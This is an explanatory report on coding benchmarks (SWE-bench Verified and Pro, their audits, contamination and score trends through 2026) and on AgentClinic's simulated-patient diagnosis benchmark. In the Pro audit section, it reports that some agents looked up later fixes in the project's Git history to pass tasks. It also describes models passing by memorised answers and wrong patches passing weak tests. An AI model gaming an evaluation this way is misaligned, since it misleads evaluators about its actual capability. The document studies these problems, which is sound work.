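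OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified, and again on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A 2 or 3 from any one developer on either scale excluded the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Counting a few other problems, the review excluded 68.3% of the tasks.

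OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the harder ones as possible. Even so, the developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in Verified. OpenAI reports that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the review had removed unfair tasks at every level of difficulty rather than simply leaving easier tasks.

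The two scores also give a rough estimate of how unfair the excluded tasks were. If GPT-4o could solve 33.2% of the tasks that survived the review, those tasks would contribute 10.5 of its 16 percentage points on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points would have to come from the excluded tasks, which means it solved about 8% of them. So the excluded tasks were much harder to pass, but some were solvable. OpenAI accepts that its filter was probably too strict.

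### SWE-bench Pro and the other versions

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* for the data company Scale AI as a harder successor. They counted 161 tasks in Verified that require changes to only one or two lines, like the username fix, and left such small edits out of Pro. Pro's gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench, and they say some tasks might take a professional days. They also capped each project at about 100 tasks, so none dominates as Django does in SWE-bench.

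Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private, to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale publishes the scores but not the code |

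The division is meant to limit contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. The startups' code was never public. The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code, but a licence is weaker protection than keeping the code private. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

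Pro's staff also rewrote vague tasks rather than throwing them out, as Verified's reviewers did. They gave every task a full problem statement and a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. If the tests expect a function or class with a particular name, the agent gets that name too.

The SWE-bench website lists two more versions. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. SWE-bench Multimodal has 480 tasks whose issues include visual material.

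### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best score in the original SWE-bench paper was 1.96%, by Anthropic's Claude 2. The model had no tools and wrote each patch in a single reply, so it was not working as an agent. A keyword search chose the files it saw, and in about 65% of tasks the search found none of the files that the gold patch changes. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8% of tasks.

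Scaffolds that let a model search, edit and run the code greatly raised scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. Elaborate scaffolds later became less necessary. In July 2025, SWE-bench's creators reached 65% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. They now use it by default on their website to compare models under equal conditions.

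The table below shows the leading scores over time. The Verified scores from 2025 to February 2026 come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The later ones come from R&D World (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system cards for its models. Pro's launch score comes from its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks solved | Source |
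|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, without tools | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent | 12.47% | SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Top of the leaderboard | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best system | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best system | 80.9% | OpenAI |
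| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |
| September 2025 | Pro, public set | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale Labs |
| June 2026 | Pro, public set | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | R&D World |

Better models account for only part of the rise from 1.96% to 95.5%. Much of the early gain came from scaffolds, and the jump in August 2024 came from a change of tasks. The rise on Verified since then is a better guide to progress, although OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination.

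Pro's scores have the same problem to a lesser extent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of Pro, reports a rise of 57 points in eight months. But GPT-5 appears on Scale's leaderboard at 41.8%, not 23.3%, in a run with high reasoning effort. Scale also gave some models 50 turns and a capped budget, and others 250 turns and no cap. Up to a third of the 57 points may therefore reflect more generous test conditions.

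Verified is now close to saturation, where top scores are too high to separate strong systems. A score of 95.5% leaves about 23 tasks unsolved, and Claude Fable 5, at 95.0%, solved only two or three fewer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has a section on Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal but none on Verified.

### What the format leaves out

SWE-bench builds its tasks only from pull requests that maintainers merged, so someone has already decided that each change is worth making. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can tell that a feature isn't worth adding or that a reported bug is intended behaviour, and agents lose no points for accepting every request.

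The agent can't ask anyone to clarify the requirements either. When the scikit-learn user asked "Is there anything I am missing?", the maintainers discussed the issue before choosing a solution. To avoid this problem, Verified excludes vague issues and Pro supplies the missing details. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Pro's scores therefore measure how well a model implements a change after receiving detailed instructions, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

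The tasks involve little software design. A 15-line change inside one function rarely requires deciding how to organize a program, and the original pipeline removed tasks whose tests depended on names introduced by the solution. SWE-bench Pro's larger tasks leave more room for design, but the agent often receives the names of the functions and classes it has to create.

SWE-bench also leaves out code review, so a patch that passes the tests is not necessarily one that maintainers would merge. A reviewer of the username fix noted that the tests didn't cover a newline at the start of a name. The programmer, Ryan Schave, found that the original `^` already handled this case and simplified the patch. An agent on SWE-bench gets no such comments, and nobody judges whether its code is readable. When Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 patches by models in 2023, they found that the models solved the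 immediate problem with little regard for the project's style. The human patches often improved the surrounding code to prevent future problems, but the tests don't measure that.

The grader also resets the repository after every task, so a clumsy fix that would make the next ten changes harder doesn't lower the agent's score. Much of long-term maintenance consists of dealing with the problems such fixes cause.

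Newer benchmarks test some of these missing parts. Two come from the SWE-bench team. In CodeClash, released in November 2025, models pursue a goal instead of completing a specified task, and in ProgramBench, released in May 2026, they write whole programs from scratch. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 long tasks in software engineering and related fields, on which agents process an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. In June 2026, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of these tasks, while the best score on Verified was 95.5%.

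## Why did OpenAI withdraw its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro?

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and featured its scores in model announcements, but stopped reporting them in February 2026. It said that the tests in many of the unsolved tasks reject correct solutions and that the leading models had seen some of the answers during training. It advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice less than five months later, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken.

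### The audit of Verified

The best score on Verified had risen by only six points in the six months before the audit. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or faults in the tasks. Its researchers picked the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

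| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A test is too narrow if it requires a particular implementation that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI's example is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The human fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing that function. An agent that corrects the diagrams without creating a function with that name fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues' original pipeline was supposed to drop tasks like this but kept this one, and three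 developers approved it for Verified in 2024.

A test is too wide if it checks for things the issue didn't ask for. In sympy-18199, the issue concerns a function that looks for every number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is always one of the answers, but the function left it out. The fix for this bug is small, but the programmer's pull request resolved three issues, and the task description contains the text of only one. The hidden tests cover all three, and the pull request also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the rest.

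Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, offers an explanation for why so many faults survived the 2024 review. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview about the audit, she says that a bad test is much easier to spot when the reviewer can compare it with a strong agent's best attempt. In 2024, reviewers had few strong attempts to look at.

### How can a model score above 84%?

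The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, or 59.4%. That means at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, since the engineers did not review the other 362. Some news coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, wrongly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark.

If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Every model scored below that until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. Claude Mythos 5, which scored 95.5%, must have passed at least 59. Readers of the forum Hacker News did a similar calculation and asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or whether Anthropic had got its score by "shady means".

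More innocent explanations are possible. A flawed task can be very hard without being impossible, and under the audit's selection rule, o3 may have solved some of the 138 tasks in some of its runs. A model that studies how pylint's programmers name things might well choose `get_annotation`, a natural name for a function that gets an annotation. An agent that tests a faulty function thoroughly might also find and fix bugs that the issue didn't mention.

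OpenAI's engineers may also have been too quick to call tasks flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators put the point of saturation at 87–95%, and Mythos 5 has scored above that range. The jump surprised people who followed the benchmark closely. One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had used Verified scores to estimate how long a task each model could handle, but never published the results because scores seemed certain to level off well below 100%.

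The remaining explanation is that the models remembered the answers. We can't determine from the scores how much each explanation contributed. With a list of the 82 tasks, outsiders could read the leading models' trajectories on them and see where the unstated names came from. But OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

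A model that solves 90% of the tasks in Verified is still almost certainly better at programming than one that solves 40%. Among the highest-scoring models, though, a gap of three points could come from guessing function names.

### Wrong fixes that pass

The developers who reviewed Verified's tasks in 2024 did not rate how likely the tests were to accept a wrong solution. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors by having the language model GPT-4o write extra tests for each task.

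The researchers used the gold patch, the fix written by a human, as the standard. They took ag patches that had already passed SWE-bench's tests, ran the new tests on both the agent's version of the program and the human version, and compared the results. A difference could also mean that the new test was bad, so two of the researchers examined each case by hand before counting it.

One of the wrong fixes was for seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. Seaborn has a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue was a request to make it handle missing data. An IBM agent deleted the missing values from the *x* list and the *y* list separately. The patch passed SWE-bench's test, which has gaps in both lists. But when only an *x* value is missing, the lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error. Real data often have gaps like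 that, so the patch had not resolved the issue.

The extra tests showed that 26 of Verified's 500 tasks had insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of the patches were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the grader. A project's tests print a log when they run, and SWE-bench uses a program called a parser to extract from the log which tests passed. The parser made mistakes when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser found 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite.

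These corrections changed 11 of the 45 rankings (24.4%) on Verified's December 2024 leaderboard and 18 of the 44 (40.9%) on Lite's. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, Amazon's agent had seven fewer solved tasks and devlo had three fewer, which left them tied at 53.6%.

The 169 wrong patches average about four for each of the 45 agents, which changes an agent's score by less than one percentage point. Many rankings still changed because the agents' scores were so close. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, since the method works only on tasks that some agent had already passed (81.6% of Verified at the time) and finds only the mistakes that GPT-4o's tests expose. Even so, lenient tests look like a smaller problem for Verified than strict ones. Lenient tests matter most when the leading scores are nearly equal,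 as they were in June 2026.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Contamination is hard to avoid in a benchmark made from popular open-source projects. Benchmark builders often add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets AI companies find the benchmark's files and keep them out of the training data. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, points out in the Latent Space interview that the original projects on GitHub contain no such string. So a company can filter out every copy of SWE-bench and still train its model on Django, including the fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers.

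OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests use a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model then added it. It was working on a copy of Django from before the change, but its training had included information about later versions.

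OpenAI then tested three models for such memories: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 could then question the three models for up to 15 turns and change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions, and OpenAI's staff read the conversations behind the examples it published.

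All three models reproduced details of some tasks. From the task number alone, Gemini wrote out the two-line gold patch for the username bug, django-11099, including the right file and line numbers and the `\Z` that Grosse had suggested. Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment from code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted. Given the number of a Django task and part of its title, GPT-5.2 supplied the exact condition that the human programmer had added.

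This is good evidence that the models had been exposed to these tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. It published a few striking examples, which a model could produce whether it had memorized five tasks or 300. The three models were versions without extended reasoning, so the results don't cover the reasoning models that achieved the highest scores.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested for contamination without an interrogator that knows the answer. They showed models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file in up to 76% of Verified's tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. The difference suggests that the models remembered Verified's tasks, although they could have had general knowledge of how famous projects like Django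 arrange their files without having seen the particular fix.

The experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) separates the two more carefully. Human experts divide each Verified issue into small pieces of information, ordered from broad to specific. The model is given the task number and a few of the broadest pieces, but not the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts check whether the model's reply contains task-specific details they haven't revealed. If it does, they can ask for more concrete evidence. Otherwise, they can reveal another piece and try again. General familiarity with Django should let a model say sensible things about the issue, but not supply its missing details.

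### What does recall say about a score?

A model that can recite a gold patch has seen the task before, but we don't know how much that raised its score. It probably made no difference for the username bug, because Grosse's report already contained the solution. But in the `edit_only` task, an agent that didn't remember the task had almost no way to know what the tests required.

OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores. An estimate would require comparing a model's results on tasks it remembers with its results on equally hard tasks it doesn't. The closest comparison is a 2024 study of short programming exercises by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra. It found gaps of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to their training data and on the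 least similar ones. Some of that gap may arise because exercises that appear often on the internet are probably easier than unusual ones.

A model's failure to recite the patch is weak evidence too, because having seen the fix in training may still make the model more likely to write it when given the faulty code.

Anthropic tried to deal with this by having another copy of Claude examine Mythos Preview's patches and estimate how likely each was to have come from memory. It looked for verbatim code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer's solution would share. Anthropic argues from this analysis that contamination doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement. The method should catch a patch that copies the original text, but it could easily miss one like GPT-5.2's, in which only the name of a single parameter came from memory.

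Contamination distorts rankings less if it affects every model about equally. Nobody outside the companies that build the models can check whether it does, because the companies don't publish their training data.

### Fresh issues and private code

One remedy is to keep replacing the tasks. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply SWE-bench's method to recent GitHub issues and add new ones over time. If a model's training data ends in March, researchers can test the model on issues opened in April or later. LiveCodeBench does the same with shorter coding problems, each with a date.

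Testing models on newly collected issues works well against memorization, but only for a while, since those issues will be in the training data of later models. It also makes progress harder to track, because models from different years are tested on different tasks, which may not be equally hard. New issues can have narrow tests too. Automatic collection makes frequent updates practical, but the audits of Verified and Pro needed several engineers per task to find the faults it had missed.

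Another remedy is to use code that was never public, as SWE-bench Pro does in its commercial set. Deng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on Pro's public tasks and 17.8% on tasks from startups' private code. GPT-5's score fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9%. The drops could be due to contamination of the public tasks or to the private code being harder to work with.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made entirely from private code, which the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks involve areas such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, solved 38.8% in September 2026. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points, and a different ten could have given a very different result.

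### The audit of Pro

Before OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, it ran its contamination test on the benchmark. Signs of memorization were much rarer and weaker than on Verified, and no model could produce a complete gold patch. Watkins said in the Latent Space interview that OpenAI also recommended Pro because its tasks were larger and more varied and left models more room to improve.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported on the tests for 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, which its author had examined with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one task requires a forum program to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a program that still required one could pass. Another task has tests that a correct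 program would fail. Its "is not one of" operator should return "true" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the tests expect "false". The original programmers had made this mistake and later corrected it, but SWE-bench Pro uses the tests from before the correction.

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026, after the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each project ran the tests and analysed the models' failures, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, were broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

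OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests are what OpenAI called narrow tests in its earlier audit. Underspecified prompts leave out something the hidden tests require, a fault OpenAI had previously called wide tests. Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from a library catalogue, where the instructions ask for one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

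Much of the disagreement between the reviews concerns low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers found about 180 tasks with faults that could block a correct solution and the agents found about 170, so the reviews otherwise roughly agree on the number of faulty tasks. Both reviews probably missed some lenient tests, because the filter relied partly on records of models failing, which are much more useful for finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. That may be why leniency was the most common fault in the LessWrong sample but not in OpenAI's audit.

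As with Verified, agents do pass some of the tasks that OpenAI calls "broken", whether by inference, luck or memory. If no agent could pass those 170 to 180 tasks, the maximum score would be 75–77%, but the best model already had 80.3%.

Some agents had also found the answers during the test. A project's history, recorded by the software Git, can include versions from after the bug was fixed, and an agent with a terminal can look them up. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, about a month before OpenAI's retraction, because some models had copied solutions this way. Testers can easily prevent this, as Epoch AI does in its own runs of Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off the network.

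Pro was contaminated too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported the model's Pro score with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization, according to Ganhotra. Anthropic attached a similar footnote to Claude Opus 4.7's scores on Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

After withdrawing support for both benchmarks, OpenAI did not name a successor. It blamed their problems on building tasks from pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and don't intend them to judge every possible solution. OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly fits this description. Its tasks still come from open-source projects, but the grading criteria cover whether a change is good enough to merge as well as whether it works.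 A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it too has an interest in the results.

### The makers' replies and OpenAI's interests

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied to the criticism of Verified on Hacker News. He agreed that 93.9% meant saturation, but said that developers whose models scored lower still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, but that SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Multimodal and the team's newer benchmarks weren't saturated yet. Another reader objected that Press hadn't addressed OpenAI's complaint, which was about unfair tests and memorized answers. Those problems can distort a score of 60% as well as one of 94%.

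Scale AI, which made Pro, does not appear to have answered the July audit publicly. In October 2026, its leaderboard page did not mention the audit and still described the public set as resistant to contamination by design. The page also says human experts checked the tests for relevance and flakiness (passing or failing at random). Scale had made some repairs before either of OpenAI's audits. In a notice dated February 9, Deng and colleagues said they had removed some outdated tests, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others they had never meant to include. A commenter on the LessWrong post had checked the whole benchmark and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter wrote that Pro's maintainers had not replied to a report.

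OpenAI has a stake in the choice of benchmarks because it sells coding agents, and its models compete on the benchmarks it recommends or rejects. The headline of Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses the company of a double standard for turning against Pro on July 9, just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, had overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI did have something to gain from dropping Pro. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8.

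The February decision is harder to explain by self-interest. OpenAI was criticizing a benchmark it had helped make, using its own model as the first example of contamination, and Latent Space noted that OpenAI was far from the lead on Pro when it recommended that benchmark. The main findings also have independent support. The LessWrong post described faulty tests in Pro months before OpenAI did, and the commenter's figure of 15–24% is fairly close to OpenAI's figures when the lenient tests are excluded. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI could have had five engineers review each of 286 tasks in the few days after a rival's success.

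The audits are still difficult to check without the labels for each task. Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should have an "audit trail" with what the reviewers removed, the tests' unstated requirements, and a separate score for any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner. He wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which now appear beside the public ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks.

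## How does AgentClinic test diagnosis with a simulated patient?

AgentClinic simulates patients because nobody can put an untried agent in front of the same real patient hundreds of times, whereas SWE-bench can use real code and real tests. One language model plays the patient, another reports test results and a third judges whether the diagnosis is correct, while the agent under test plays the doctor. The agent's score is the share of patients it diagnoses correctly.

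### The four roles

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) bases its format on a practical exam in which medical students examine actors who have learned a patient's story. Each case is a structured file, and each of the four models gets a different part of it.

| Role | Information in its prompt | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (the agent under test) | A brief, such as "Evaluate the patient presenting with chest pain, palpitations, and shortness of breath" | Ask questions, order tests and name the disease |
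| Patient | Symptoms and medical history, but not the diagnosis | Answer the doctor's questions |
| Measurement | Findings of the physical examination and test results | Report a result when the doctor requests it |
| Moderator | The correct diagnosis | Decide whether the doctor named the same disease |

In most experiments the doctor has 20 turns, and can use each one to speak to the patient or request a test, such as a blood count. At the end it states its diagnosis in its own words, without a list of options. The moderator, an LLM judge, compares this text with the correct diagnosis and answers only "Yes" or "No" to whether they are the same disease.

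Schmidgall and colleagues didn't test how much the scores depend on the choice of moderator. A newer benchmark of general practice, *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), offers some reassurance. Two senior physicians re-marked 200 answers that GPT-5.4 had judged, and on diagnosis their average agreement with the model was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger judge than the models of 2024, but comparing two names for a disease is one of the easier tasks for a judge.

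### One case from start to finish

A pulmonary embolism is a blockage, usually a blood clot, in an artery of the lung. In a simplified case, the doctor's brief might list chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath, which would fit a heart attack or a panic attack just as well. According to the patient's file, the pain came on suddenly and is worse on breathing in, and one calf has been swollen since a long flight.

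The doctor asks when the pain started and what makes it worse, and the patient answers. The patient may not mention the calf unless the doctor asks about the legs or recent travel. Suppose the doctor asks about one of these on its fifth turn. It then requests an electrocardiogram, which shows a fast but otherwise normal heartbeat, and a CT scan of the lung arteries, which shows the clot. The doctor ends the consultation by writing "DIAGNOSIS READY" followed by its diagnosis. If it writes only "PE", the moderator has to recognize the abbreviation for pulmonary embolism.

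The doctor agent has to decide what to look for before it has reason to suspect the right disease. An exam question would have mentioned the calf early on, but in AgentClinic the agent has to ask about it, and if it never does, it has less reason to order the scan.

The simulation can also mislead a careful doctor. In the original version of the benchmark, *AgentClinic* (2024), the measurement model replies "NORMAL READINGS" when the file has no result for a requested test. Doctors often order a D-dimer blood test when they suspect a clot, because a normal result makes a clot unlikely in a low-risk patient. If the patient does have a clot and the file contains the scan but no D-dimer, a doctor who sensibly orders the test gets false evidence against the correct diagnosis.

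### Where the cases come from

| Case set | Source | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic-MedQA | Questions from the US medical licensing exam | 215 |
| AgentClinic-MIMIC-IV | Anonymized hospital records | 200 |
| AgentClinic-NEJM | Image challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 120 |
| AgentClinic-Spec | Case reports from nine specialties | 260 |
| AgentClinic-Lang | Exam cases in seven languages | 749 |

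GPT-4 turned the exam questions and hospital records into case files, and people checked each file. GPT-4 also translated the cases for the language set. Native speakers corrected the translations, but they weren't required to have medical training. For the hospital set, the benchmark's developers used only patients with a single diagnosis, which simplifies marking but excludes many hospital patients.

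The image cases come with a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The doctor either sees it at the start or has to ask for it.

In one extension, Schmidgall and colleagues gave the doctor tools such as textbook search, web search and a notebook that it keeps from one patient to the next. In another, they wrote instructions to introduce 23 biases in the patient or the doctor. One tells the patient to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. Another tells the doctor about a recent patient with similar symptoms, to see whether it will jump to the same conclusion.

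### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

The journal version of the paper appeared in April 2026, but the models in it are much older, so its scores are history. These are the results for eight of the 11 models:

| Doctor model | Exam cases solved | Hospital cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
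| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The image cases were even harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 37.2% when given the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to request the image.

GPT-4o's place in the table is surprising because it was newer than GPT-4 and did very well on the same kind of question in exam form. GPT-5 answered 95.84% of MedQA's multiple-choice questions correctly, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). GPT-4o therefore scored about 91% on the exam, compared with 34.2% in the simulated clinic. Schmidgall and colleagues found that models' exam scores only weakly predicted their AgentClinic scores. They compare this with research showing that doctors' licensing-exam results poorly predict their later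 performance in hospital training.

OpenBioLLM is a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, and it solved three times as many exam cases as Llama 3 70B. Medical knowledge may explain some of that gap, but Llama 3 also improved from about 21% to 41% in a separate experiment when it could keep a notebook. One note from these experiments was that the timing and onset of symptoms can provide useful clues, which a model would already have learned from any medical textbook. Llama 3's low score therefore seems to reflect poor interviewing as well as gaps in its medical knowledge.

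### Why is the clinic harder than the exam?

An exam question supplies all the relevant facts. To find out how many of them a doctor agent obtains for itself, Schmidgall and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4's consultations and compared them with the original questions. GPT-4 obtained 67% of the facts on average, with 72% in the consultations that ended in a correct diagnosis and 63% in the others.

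Missing facts probably explain some of the wrong diagnoses, but the nine-point gap is too small for them to explain all of them. GPT-4 often succeeded while missing more than a quarter of the facts, and often failed with almost two thirds of them. Harder diseases may also have symptoms that are harder to elicit, in which case the low coverage would partly reflect the difficulty of the case.

AgentClinic also removes the answer options. The image challenges give some evidence of how much harder this makes diagnosis, because the journal publishes them with a list of possible answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer was on that list 60% of the time. Seeing the list would have ruled out the other 40% of its wrong answers, although GPT-4 might then have picked another wrong option.

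*ClinVerse* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison with newer models by keeping the question open-ended and changing only how the agent gets its information. GPT-5.6-Luna did best overall but still fell clearly short of the reference result with full information.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, found that the effect of conversation on diagnostic accuracy varies greatly between models. Their benchmark has 333 cases written by clinicians, and they compared a full consultation with a single reply to the patient's intake notes. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed 29.4% of patients correctly in conversation, 34.5 percentage points lower than from the notes. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, presumably because it could order tests and ask about things the notes left out.

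### What moves the score besides medical skill

The number of turns has a large effect. With GPT-4 as the doctor, the results on the exam cases were:

| Turns allowed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

Part of the drop at 10 turns came from consultations in which GPT-4 gave no diagnosis. The decline after 20 turns is harder to explain, since a doctor doesn't have to use the extra turns. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 handled longer conversations poorly. The decline could also be due to chance. With 215 patients, the scores of two equally good doctors could easily differ by up to nine points, so the result for 25 turns is weak evidence of a decline and the result for 30 is borderline.

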